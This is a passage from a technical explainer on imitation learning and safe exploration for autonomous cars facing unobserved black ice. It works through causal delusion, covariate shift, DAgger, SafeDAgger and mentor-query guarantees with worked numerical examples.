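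where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the drive. They count the imitator as a match if the gap shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

Demonstrations alone can be enough only if the history eventually reveals what the imitator needs to know about the hidden variable. In Swamy and colleagues' gambling game, this fails only when the feedback is wrong exactly half the time, which makes it uninformative. Mistakes must also be recoverable. Swamy and colleagues use $H$ for the most that one mistake can reduce performance if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Finally, the set of candidate policies must include one whose errors die away.

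Under these conditions, a learner that drives during training, with either a simulator or an expert to consult, has a strong guarantee. If it still differs from the expert by $\varepsilon$ late in the drive, the long-run gap is at most $H\varepsilon$ when it learns from an expert, or $\varepsilon$ when it learns by matching rewards in a simulator, because early mistakes drop out of the average. For a learner that has only recordings, the bound is the sum of its errors over the whole drive. That sum can grow without limit even if the errors shrink toward zero, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. Swamy and colleagues show that for some problems the gap is about as large as the sum, so a better proof could not give a much smaller bound in general.

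In one of their simulations, the imitator had to make a four-legged body run at a target speed that it found out only at step 200. Every method imitated the expert better from then on, but the methods that had consulted the expert during training improved the most.

Ice makes these conditions harder to meet. On a straight, empty road, a driver may get no sign from the tyres that it is icy. An expert who takes over after a collision can't undo it, so $H$ is enormous, whereas a losing pull in the gambling game leaves the player exactly where they were. The long-run average is also a very lenient measure, because a crash would not affect it at all if the car could then drive perfectly for ever.

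Newer work allows the hidden variable to change during a drive, as ice does on a real road. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses only a fixed set of demonstrations and also allows for disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator observes. For example, a gust of wind may affect both the car's position and the recorded steering, and a model trained to copy the recording would reproduce the resulting pattern as if the expert had intended it.

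Their solution relies on disturbances being short-lived. If a gust has no connection with anything more than $k$ steps earlier, the history up to that point, $h_{t-k}$, helps to predict the present situation but is unrelated to the present gust. The method looks for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0,$$

so that its errors average out to zero whatever the older history was. This requires the disturbance to add to the expert's intended action, and the engineer must know $k$ or an upper limit on it, which data generally can't confirm.

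In a simulated ticket-pricing task, where the expert's private information changed roughly every 30 steps, the method came closest to the expert when $k$ was 1. When $k$ was 20, it did little better than a method that ignored the private information, because history that old was of little use for inferring current conditions.

For ice, the method has a more basic limitation. It learns the average of what the expert would do given the history, which in the recordings includes the expert's own actions. This removes the effect of gusts, but a car that follows the policy can still treat its own speed as a sign of a dry road. Shao and colleagues' guarantee allows for this error. It bounds the total shortfall over a drive by $T^2(c\,\varepsilon\nu + 2\delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learning error, $\nu$ measures how weakly the older history predicts the present, $c$ depends on the disturbances,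 and $\delta$ is the largest amount of uncertainty that the history leaves about the expert's private information. At the start of a drive, $\delta$ is not small because there is no history to reveal ice.

A more modest aim is partial identification, which means finding the range of answers consistent with the data. According to Shao and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues (2024) showed that exact imitation is impossible without extra assumptions and developed robust methods for such cases. If the expert never drives fast on ice, the recordings are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 that a fast car on ice fails to stop for an obstacle. A car that always drove fast could then fail on anywhere from 0% to 20% of stretches, and more recordings would not narrow the range. The braking formula would narrow it, but it comes from outside the demonstrations.

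### Skids that the expert never had

If the car receives the forecast, the variable is no longer hidden. Covariate shift remains, however, because the car can still end up in situations that the expert's drives don't cover.

Small errors can add up quickly. If a clone makes one wrong choice in 1,000 in familiar situations and recovers every time, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average in a drive of 100 decisions. If instead its first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, and every later choice is wrong too, the average is about 5. In this worst case, doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the average number of mistakes, which is why $T^2$ appears in Shao and colleagues' bound.

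Demonstrations alone can be enough in the easiest of the three regimes of covariate shift that Spencer and colleagues (2021) distinguish, as summarised by Swamy and colleagues. In that regime, the imitator could learn the expert's policy, and cloning matches the expert given enough data and a large enough model. In the two harder regimes, the expert's policy is not one the imitator could learn, so errors compound and the imitator needs a simulator or an expert it can consult. Missing information, such as a forecast that the car doesn't get, can put a problem in a harder regime.

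Spencer and colleagues also found that cloning works if the imitator never meets any situation much more often than the expert did. On the icy road, the clone without a memory drives fast on ice about 15 times as often as the expert. For a clone with a memory, the whole history is part of the situation. If it learns nothing from the tyres, it drives fast on ten icy stretches in a row about five trillion times as often as the expert. A less consistent expert would drive fast on repeated icy stretches more often, lowering the ratio, which also explains why such an expert is safer to copy.

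A car that has the forecast should be in the easy regime, where demonstrations alone are enough given sufficient data, but learning to handle skids would take a lot of data. An expert who slows down for ice rarely skids. If the expert skids on one icy stretch in 1,000 (an invented figure), engineers would have to record about 100,000 icy stretches to collect 100 skids, and those would differ in speed, angle and grip. The car is likely to skid more often than the expert because its steering will be slightly worse, and it would have few examples of how to recover.

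Vuorio and colleagues mention two common remedies. One is to query the expert, and the other is to add noise to the expert's actions during recording so that the demonstrations include corrections. On a real icy road, adding noise would mean deliberately causing skids with a person at the wheel.

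## Why can the car not find out by trying?

A car that follows the interventional policy draws the right conclusions from what happens on the road, but it has to choose its first speed before anything has happened.

### The first stretch

At the start of a drive, both formulas for the belief give the prior probability, so the interventional car behaves like the deluded one. It drives fast with probability 0.77, whether or not the road is icy. In 1,000 drives, it starts fast on ice 154 times, compared with 10 for the expert. If an obstacle appears on one stretch in 100 (another invented figure), about 1.5 of the car's 1,000 drives end in a crash on the first stretch, compared with 0.1 of the expert's.

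Braking for the obstacle reveals the ice almost at once, but too late for the car to stop.

If the road is clear, the car can use what it learns, but it learns slowly. Suppose again that a wheel slips on half of fast icy stretches and a tenth of fast dry ones, and that driving slowly gives no information about ice. On an icy drive, the chance of driving fast falls only from 0.77 on the first stretch to 0.67 on the second. Half of the fast stretches pass without a slip, and after one of those the chance of driving fast again rises to 0.84.

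Learning only from crashes would be even slower, because only one stretch in 100 has an obstacle and driving recklessly on the other 99 looks like success. After 50 fast stretches without a crash, a car that ignored slips would still estimate the probability of ice at 0.13.

The trained imitator that Vuorio and colleagues describe works in much the same way. At each step it draws a value of the hidden variable at random from its belief, acts as the expert would for that value, and updates the belief. In the first version of their paper, they acknowledge that this works only if a wrong draw doesn't lead the imitator into situations the true expert would never have visited. Their example is a robot that accidentally pushes an object out of its reach, after which no expert's policy could finish the task. A car that draws "dry" on an icy road and then meets an obstacle is in the same position.

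Vuorio and colleagues' simple remedy is to let the imitator attempt the task several times and to reset the world after each attempt, or *episode*. In a laboratory, someone can put an object back on the table, but nobody can undo a collision on a public road. They write that solving the problem without resets in arbitrary environments requires methods beyond behavioural cloning, and they leave it to future work.

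### Promises about the long run

Vuorio and colleagues prove that the interventional policy approaches the expert's as the drive continues indefinitely, provided that the road's responses eventually reveal the hidden variable. Their exploration method also needs recurrence, but in the exploring car's drives instead of the expert's. The car can achieve this if it can get from any situation to any other, a property called *ergodicity*. A crash that wrecks the car breaks ergodicity, because the car can't then return to normal driving.

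Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment ergodic if an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. They complain that researchers treat ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all the theory of learning by trial and error assumes in some form that every error is recoverable, either because the world can be reset or because the loss from a single action is capped. Theorists usually measure success by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best possible choices, and ask that regret per step shrink to zero. By that measure, a single capped loss makes no difference in the long run, as with the average imitation gap.

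Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with such guarantees essentially rely on trying everything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* why this is dangerous when some actions are fatal. They study asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to eventually do as well as anyone could from wherever it has ended up, in every environment that a computer could simulate.

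Their proof begins with an action that the agent has tried $n$ times and given up on. Some possible world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in that world the next attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. An agent that never tries again would fail in that world, so the guarantee forces it to try again, infinitely often. If each attempt carries a risk of destruction of at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero. The only other possibility is that the agent loses the ability to reach the danger at all, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. (The proof assumes that the true world offers no way to get near-maximal rewards for ever.)

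Even a wrecked car satisfies the requirement, because every policy does equally badly after the wreck, so the car's policy does as well as any other.

The theorem applies to an agent that can't rule out any computable world in advance. A car's designers can rule out many, including those in which ice grips better on the thousandth attempt, so the theorem doesn't mean that every car that learns will crash. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving car crashes as the sort of problem one might expect to fade as AI advances. The theorem does rule out using asymptotic optimality as the goal for a learner that can be destroyed.

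### Keeping a way back

*Safe exploration* means exploration that keeps the risk of irreversible harm below a stated limit. Moldovan and Abbeel define it by the ability to return. Suppose that someone recalls the learner at a random time $T$, when it is in situation $S_T$. Its exploring policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{reach home from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta,$$

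where the average covers both the learner's uncertainty about the world and the chance events along the way.

On the icy road, "home" could be an undamaged car driving slowly. After one fast stretch, the car can still return home with probability $1 - 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.998$, so a minimum of $\delta = 0.99$ permits it. After ten fast stretches in a row, the probability falls to $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.981$, which is below the minimum. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore apply the definition to whole policies, because a list of permitted actions would either allow or forbid driving fast regardless of how often the car had already done it.

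They also warn against planning with average dynamics. The average friction coefficient in the example is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, but no road in the example has this coefficient. A car that planned with it would conclude that it could stop within 40 m from 19.7 m/s. On ice, where the coefficient is 0.1, it would hit the obstacle at about 18 m/s. Having a way home in each possible world is also not enough if the way differs between worlds, because the learner has to know which world it is in to know which way to take.

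Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore impose a stricter condition than $\delta$-safety, one that a computer can check quickly. It subtracts a penalty wherever the learner is unsure what an action does, which keeps the learner safe but can also forbid harmless exploration. They tested it on simulated grids, including one of Martian terrain.

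In one of their informal examples, a driver who wants to get good at driving on snow might first go slowly to a wide open space and push the limits there, where there is nothing to hit and a skid is recoverable. But the driver has to take ordinary roads to reach that space, and learns little there about a different road on a different morning.

Recent methods try to learn from data which actions leave the learner able to return to where it started. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a "reversibility shield" that estimates the probability of returning to the starting situations after each action, and lets the learner act freely only while the estimate stays above a threshold. To train the estimate, someone has to label the situations from which there is no return. The benchmark also covers MoRe-Free, which plans whole trajectories to avoid traps but still got stuck in many of them early in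 learning. A shield that has only the car's observations also can't tell an icy stretch from a dry one, so its best estimate of the probability of return after driving fast would be the average, 0.998, on both.

### Speeding up in small steps

Perhaps the car could explore gently, starting at 8 m/s, which is safe in the example even on ice, and speeding up a little at a time. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) formalize this idea in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the best of many possible decisions without ever trying one whose outcome falls below a safety threshold. They tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for injured patients.

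SafeOpt needs at least one decision that the engineer already knows to be safe. It also needs a limit $L$ on how fast the outcome can change from one decision to the next. Let $f(v)$ be the distance the car has to spare at speed $v$, which is 40 m minus its stopping distance. If $\ell(v)$ is a lower bound on $f(v)$ from measurements so far, the car may add a new speed $v'$ to its safe set when

$$\ell(v) - L\,|v' - v| \ge 0.$$

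Measurements are noisy in practice, so Sui and colleagues compute $\ell$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions that gives the uncertainty of its predictions. They prove that, with high probability, every decision the algorithm tries is safe, and that it eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach.

In the example, each extra m/s adds at most about 21 m to the stopping distance (the increase at 20 m/s on ice), so $L$ is 21. Suppose the car makes an emergency stop on a clear stretch at each new speed, measures the distance exactly, and then raises its speed as far as the rule permits.

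| Stops made | Highest permitted speed, dry road | Highest permitted speed, ice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 m/s | 8.00 m/s |
| 1 | 9.5 m/s | 8.16 m/s |
| 5 | 14.4 m/s | 8.36 m/s |
| 10 | 18.1 m/s | 8.38 m/s |
| 16 | 20 m/s | 8.38 m/s |

The method works on both roads. The car reaches full speed after sixteen stops on the dry road. On ice, its steps shrink and it never exceeds 8.38 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within 40 m. A car that knew the braking formula could calculate the friction from its first stop, which takes about 4 m of braking on a dry road and 33 m on ice.

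All of this assumes that friction is the same along the whole road. The car can still manage if friction changes smoothly. To stop within 40 m from 20 m/s, it needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.68. Suppose that friction never falls by more than 0.1 over 100 m. If the car measures 0.8, friction is then guaranteed to stay at or above 0.68 for the next 120 m. The car can drive fast for 80 m before it has to measure again, leaving the last 40 m for stopping.

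An isolated patch of ice breaks this assumption. A bridge or a shaded bend can freeze while the road on either side stays dry, so friction may fall from 0.8 to 0.1 within a metre. A car may reach such a patch at 20 m/s after sixteen successful stops, none of which could have revealed the ice. If an obstacle then appears with 30 m available for braking, the car will hit it if more than about 5 m of that distance is icy. With 10 m of ice, the impact speed is about 8 m/s.

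The engineer could allow for such sharp drops by choosing a larger limit on how much friction can change per metre. But if friction can fall by 0.7 in a metre, a measurement of 0.8 guarantees enough grip for only the next 17 cm, so the car can never drive fast.

Later methods have the same weakness. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover expands its safe set as SafeOpt does, but enters a new place only if it can also get back. Unlike SafeOpt, this method covers a learner that moves around, provided that its actions have predictable results. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves safety at every step, not just on average. The argument is that the starting situations are safe, each new one is close enough to an old one to be safe too, and the learner never leaves the safe set.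 The proof fails if there is an unexpectedly sharp change anywhere.

Experiments on slippery roads suggest that success at a low speed can be a poor guide to what will happen at the next higher speed. In the snow tests in *VLM-CASE* (2026), two controllers that did not adapt their limits to the road completed only 6 of 18 runs. They succeeded at the lowest speed on each map and left the lane at every higher speed. A controller that took the lower friction into account completed all 18. The failing controllers stayed closer to the centre of the lane on average, 0.05 m off against 0.20 m, but a run ended when the car left the lane, so their averages came mostly from the easy driving before that point.

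*Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) also tests a sudden change of surface. It simulates a car that starts on 23 m of dry road, with its friction estimate set to dry, and then crosses five slipperier sections. At the start of the first, the friction coefficient drops straight from 1.0 to 0.3, which is still much more grip than on the example's ice.

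### Never learning that the road is dry

A car that always drives at 8 m/s avoids these crashes, but it may never discover that it could go faster. If it also brakes gently, it gets almost no evidence about the road from its tyres, and an interventional car's belief in ice stays at about 0.20 however far it goes. Driving slowly adds 12.5 minutes to a 10 km trip, and the delay is unnecessary on the four trips in five when the road is dry.

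The two-speed car in the example is stuck in this way. Going from 8 to 20 m/s is a jump of 12 m/s, so at 21 m per m/s the rule for expanding the safe set would require 252 m to spare. Even on a dry road, the car has only 32 m. It could reach 20 m/s safely through the speeds in between, but it can drive only at 8 or 20 m/s.

Liaw and Plaut study this dilemma in a model with two actions. The learner can abstain, which always earns zero, or commit to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned. They prove that caution is necessary, because a learner that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to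 zero, because a world where committing is good and a world where it is disastrous look identical until the learner commits.

Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm commits only in situations close enough to a familiar one, and stops committing wherever the results are bad. This rule suits a car facing its first snowstorm, but it doesn't help with black ice, which looks like a familiar road. The algorithm also accepts larger mistakes the longer it is expected to operate, because later rewards can make up for them. They acknowledge that every error in their model can be repaired if operation lasts long enough.

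Giving up on exploration can be rational. Cohen and colleagues describe an ideal Bayesian agent that can take a guaranteed reward of 1/2 or gamble on an action that may start to yield a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The gamble is worthwhile at first. After a failure at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the action will ever yield that reward at 1 in 103 or less, and it never tries again, even if it is wrong. They consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep trying.

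A car could avoid both failures by exploring only when it has a verified backup plan. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a planner that does this. Each time it plans, it generates pairs of manoeuvres, one that would reveal something about the unknown quantity and a backup that would not. It discards any pair that fails a safety check or would take too much time or effort, then picks the most informative of the rest. If no pairs remain, it continues with the plan it has already checked.

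For the icy road, the strictest version of the check would allow an action only if it were safe at every friction value from 0.1 to 0.8. The car could not drive at 20 m/s towards a possible obstacle, but it could brake hard from 8 m/s on a clear road, and one such stop would show whether it could go faster.

Simulated flights of a drone with unknown air resistance suggest that a little exploration can be enough. In one scenario, the drone reached its goal in 10.0 seconds with this planner and in 18.7 seconds without learning. A planner that rewarded information for its own sake took 14.0 seconds, although it learned slightly more about the air resistance. A drone that learned only from its normal flight took 10.8 seconds, so it hardly needed to explore. A car driving slowly in a straight line does not learn how slippery the road is from its normal driving.

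Naveed and colleagues also simulated a racing car with unknown tyre friction, where the check allows a small probability of failure. In both cases they assume that the unknown quantity lies within known bounds and stays constant for the whole mission. On a road with isolated ice, the check would therefore let the car drive fast onto the ice after a stop on the dry part.

Physical tests of this kind of learning are at an early stage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a system that learns the road's friction while the car is drifting, but leaves safe learning on a small physical race car to future work. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the guarantees of two earlier methods that work without a mentor assume that the learner starts with a policy it knows to be safe with some margin,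 that someone resets it periodically, and that it can observe how unsafe each action was. Driving at 8 m/s meets the first condition only if the friction coefficient is not much below 0.1. Nobody resets a car on a public road, and a car that drives fast over ice on a clear road without slipping gets no sign that this was unsafe.

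## What can a human expert add?

An expert who has heard the forecast can tell the car to slow down before it detects any ice. Recordings contain this advice only for situations the expert encountered. If the car can ask the expert questions, it can also get advice about its own mistakes.

### Labels for the car's own drives

The standard method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced to deal with covariate shift. It works in rounds:

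1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy by behavioural cloning.
2. That policy drives. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken. These answers are labels for training and don't control the car.
3. The engineers add the new situations and labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the policy that does best on validation data.

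Ross and colleagues tried this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert steering. Extra laps by the expert did not improve the clone, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of about 1,000 examples, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the clone had no examples of how to get free, which DAgger added in later rounds.

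Their guarantee compares the total cost $J$ of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ over $T$ steps with that of the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon + c.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of the best available policy in the situations the learners reach, and $c$ is a constant. The term $u$, like Swamy and colleagues' $H$, is the largest extra cost that one mistake can cause if the expert then takes over. For plain cloning, the extra cost can be as large as $T^2\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ measured on the expert's own drives.

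The improvement depends on $u$ being small. It was small in the racing game because the game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. If a wreck adds 1 to the loss on every remaining step, $u$ is about $T$, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. Ice also keeps $\varepsilon$ high, because the car has no evidence about the road on the first stretch of a drive. So it and the expert choose different speeds there 35% of the time, even after unlimited labelling.

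### Why the labels remove the delusion

Causal delusion arises because a fast first stretch is good evidence of a dry road in the recordings but not on the car's own drives. Suppose the expert and the car each make 1,000 drives, and consider only those with a fast first stretch.

| Who drove the first stretch | Icy drives | Dry drives | Expert would drive the second stretch fast |
|---|---|---|---|
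| Expert | 10 | 760 | 94% |
| Car | 154 | 616 | 77% |

The expert's label for the second stretch reflects the actual road, whatever the car did on the first. A network that learns from the second row therefore learns that its own fast driving is no evidence about ice, but it can still use wheel slip as evidence. If a wheel slips on half of fast icy stretches and a tenth of fast dry ones, about 139 of the car's 770 fast starts include a slip. The expert would drive fast next on 45% of those, the same figure that the interventional formula gives.

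In what Ortega and colleagues call *counterfactual teaching*, the learner predicts the expert's action, then draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done. The loss depends only on the probability the learner had given to the expert's action, so the learner is never penalised for the action it took.

They also explain why recordings can't replace the expert here. If the car starts slowly where the recorded expert started fast, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. The engineer could switch to a recording that begins slowly, but in the example such a recording has a 0.83 probability of coming from an icy road, so switching would bring the delusion back.

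Unlike counterfactual teaching, DAgger keeps the expert's original drives in the data. This matters for ice because a network that can't distinguish the expert's drives from the car's own will average the two rows of the table. With one round of each, it would follow a fast stretch with another 85% of the time. After twenty rounds of equal size, this falls to 78%, close to the correct 77%.

Vuorio and colleagues tested DAgger on the three simulated control tasks in which ordinary clones with a memory had failed. In the first, the learner had to land a spacecraft without knowing whether the controls for its left and right engines were swapped. In the second, a running animal had to match a target speed, and in the third, a four-legged body had to reach a hidden goal. The learner got only noisy hints about the speed and the goal. On all three tasks, DAgger quickly came close to the performance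 of an imitator trained with the hidden variable.

That is good evidence that expert labels remove the delusion, but the conditions were favourable. The experts were trained networks with access to the hidden variable, and they could answer any number of questions for free. Mistakes were also easy to correct. The four-legged body could set off the wrong way and turn round, and Vuorio and colleagues think the expert's help with such recoveries gave DAgger a particular advantage there. They acknowledge that a human expert might be expensive or impossible to query.

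### Who is at risk during the lessons

In plain DAgger, the learner drives while the expert labels the correct actions. These labels are saved for training and don't control the car, so if the expert answers "slow" on a real icy road, the car still continues at 20 m/s.

The first round is the most dangerous because the deluded clone does the driving. Suppose it makes 1,000 training drives of ten stretches each, an obstacle appears on one stretch in 100, and the tyres give no warning. The clone would crash about 15 times, compared with about once for the expert. Later rounds are safer, but even a fully trained car starts fast on ice as often as before, because the labels correct its delusion but it still can't tell at the start whether the road is icy.

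Ross and colleagues let the expert drive part of the time during training. This helps in the early rounds, when the policy is poor, but their guarantee requires the expert's average share of the driving to shrink to zero as the rounds go on.

SafeDAgger hands control to the expert when the learner seems likely to go wrong. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) adds a second network, the *safety policy*, which takes in features that the driving network computes from the camera image. It predicts whether the driving network's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. Zhang and Cho set the threshold at 2.5% of the full steering range, which marked roughly a fifth of the initial examples as unsafe. When the safety policy predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only these situations are added to the training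 data, with the expert's labels. The expert therefore labels far fewer examples than in DAgger.

The tests used TORCS, a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a rule-based controller that knew the exact positions and speeds of all the cars. A driving network trained only by cloning drove badly on its own. With the safety policy, it completed its test laps without trouble, and the expert drove only 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the network drove perfectly without help, though the tests lasted at most three laps per track. Plain DAgger improved more slowly on the same number of training examples.

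None of this would detect black ice, because the safety policy ignores braking and relies on the same camera as the driving network. Suppose it predicted differences in speed instead. Wherever the car chose to drive fast, the expert would disagree 23% of the time, but the image would not show when. A safety policy that hands over control only when disagreement is more likely than not would never hand over. With a threshold below 23%, it would hand over on every fast stretch.

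Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicts the deviation one second ahead, with similar results. At 20 m/s, the example car travels 20 m in one second, but it needs 204 m to stop from that speed on ice.

### Letting the human decide

A supervisor who knows the forecast can notice danger without relying on a network. They can take over whenever they want, and the car can learn from what they do. This is probably the most natural arrangement for a road vehicle with a safety driver.

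*Learning from Human Driving* (2026) combines human takeovers with DAgger. The full system had an overall driving score of 35.6, compared with 12.7 without the DAgger component. Capping human intervention at 1,500 frames made performance fall sharply, possibly below that of an earlier system, so a little human help may not always be better than none. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because the system also learns to predict when a human will take over, and predicts badly when it has too little human driving to learn from.

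People also react late. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses takeovers by real drivers and warns that a car that copies them directly may learn the delay as well. The paper's remedy is to add copies of each correction that start 0.5 seconds earlier, 1 second earlier, and so on. This seems sensible when a driver swerves slightly late at a junction, but on ice the shift would have to be much longer. To stop for an obstacle that comes into view at 40 m, the fast car would have to start braking about 8.2 seconds before anyone could see it, which is longer than the six seconds the system plans ahead. For a takeover on ice to be useful, the driver has to act on the forecast, before the obstacle is visible.

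According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), learning from interventions works well only if the expert intervenes consistently. The paper describes an earlier method, Expert Intervention Learning, which accounts for the expert's delay in taking over. It marks the driving as bad from shortly before a takeover until shortly before the expert gives back control, and marks the rest of the drive as good.

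If silence is treated as approval, the takeovers that protect people during training can teach the delusion again. Suppose a supervisor who knows the forecast interrupts 95% of the car's fast stretches on ice and 5% of those on dry road. About 1.3% of the uninterrupted fast stretches are then on ice, which matches the deluded car's belief after one fast stretch. During training this belief is correct, because the supervisor's silence is evidence of a dry road. After the supervisor has left the car, silence is no longer evidence about the road, but a network trained on those drives may still take an uninterrupted fast stretch as a sign that there is no ice. Plain DAgger avoids this only because nobody interrupts the car when it drives fast on ice.

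Much of the experimental evidence comes from artificial experts. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), in which the learner decides when it needs help, uses trained networks in place of people because human trials take a long time and their results vary a lot. That variation justifies a controlled experiment, but it also suggests that results with a network that is consistent and never tires may not carry over to a human driver.

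### Asking for help on the road

After training, a car could still ask an expert when it is unsure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* works out when this can keep a learner safe. At each step $t$, the learner observes an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The action $y_t$ has a probability $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ of avoiding catastrophe, which the learner never observes. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ steps safely minus its own:

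$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Multiplying the probabilities means that good driving later cannot make up for a crash.

The first theorem shows that if the number of the learner's questions to the mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, then in the worst case the regret approaches 1, meaning that the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

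The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the learner asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. In the proof's construction, each wrong action lowers the learner's chance of survival by an average of 1/40,000. Over a million steps, that chance falls to about 1 in 77,000.

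The second theorem gives conditions under which asking does work. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the learner knows and could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. There must also be *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action for a similar input is nearly as safe as the mentor's action for the current one:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

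The algorithm mostly follows the candidate policies that have agreed most with the mentor, and it queries the mentor occasionally at random to keep this comparison up to date. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every input where the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. Its regret and the share of steps on which it queries the mentor then both shrink to zero. This result means little unless the mentor is almost always safe, since a learner can easily match a mentor who crashes.

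How often the learner has to ask depends on the number of dimensions $n$ of the input. The bound on the number of questions grows as

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. For a million decisions, this is 10% of them when $n = 1$, 25% when $n = 2$ and 72% when $n = 10$. To bring the share down to 1% with ten dimensions would take about $10^{84}$ decisions. These are upper bounds for the worst case, and a real car could need far fewer questions, but as a promise about how soon the mentor could go home they are nearly useless.

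Plaut and colleagues extend the result to a learner whose actions determine which situations it meets next, as a car's do. The learner has to earn high rewards as well as stay safe. The theorem compares it with a mentor who starts from the same point, so a wrecked car counts as a failure. They show that both the average regret and the rate of asking the mentor can still shrink to zero.

Neither theorem covers the case where the mentor knows a forecast that the learner can't see. In both, the mentor's policy is a function of the input that the learner observes, so the mentor must do the same thing on two stretches that look identical, whereas an expert who knows which one is icy would drive them differently. The local generalisation condition also fails, because the distance between two identical images is zero and driving fast would therefore have to be as safe on the icy stretch as on the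 dry one. To use these results, engineers would have to give the car some input that differs between icy and dry roads.

### The right expert, at the right time

An expert who hasn't heard the forecast can add little about black ice. If they can't tell icy stretches from dry ones, they will label both the same way, and the car will learn to ignore the difference.

Zhang and Cho, citing earlier work on drones, note that people cannot steer well when the vehicle doesn't respond to them, which makes their labels less accurate, and that they tire quickly. A remote operator who labels a skid from video presumably has the same difficulty, because they feel neither the slip nor the effect of their own steering. But drivers in the car are also poor judges of friction, and for choosing a speed, a remote operator with the forecast may well be more useful than a driver without it.

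The theory assumes that the mentor answers before the car has to act. The car can see 40 m ahead and would cover that distance in two seconds at 20 m/s, so it has to ask before it speeds up. If it drives at 8 m/s for ten seconds while it waits, it arrives six seconds later than it would have at 20 m/s, which is a short delay for an answer that applies to the whole drive.

The car must also detect when it should ask. Suppose it asks whenever its belief that the road is icy is above 5%. An interventional car starts at 20%, so it asks before the first stretch. If the expert answers "fast", the belief falls to 1.3%, this time for a good reason, and the car needn't ask again. If the expert answers "slow", the belief rises to 83%. If the car can ask one question per drive and follows the answer, fast starts on ice fall from 154 to 10 in 1,000 drives, the same number as when the expert drives.

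A deluded car also starts with a 20% belief that the road is icy, and asks the expert. But if nobody answers and it drives off fast, it treats its own speed as evidence against ice, so its belief falls to 1.3% and it stops asking. If a slip is five times as likely on ice, as assumed earlier, one slip raises the belief to 6% and the car asks again. If it still gets no answer and slips on a second fast stretch, the belief drops to 1.7% despite the slip, and it stops asking.

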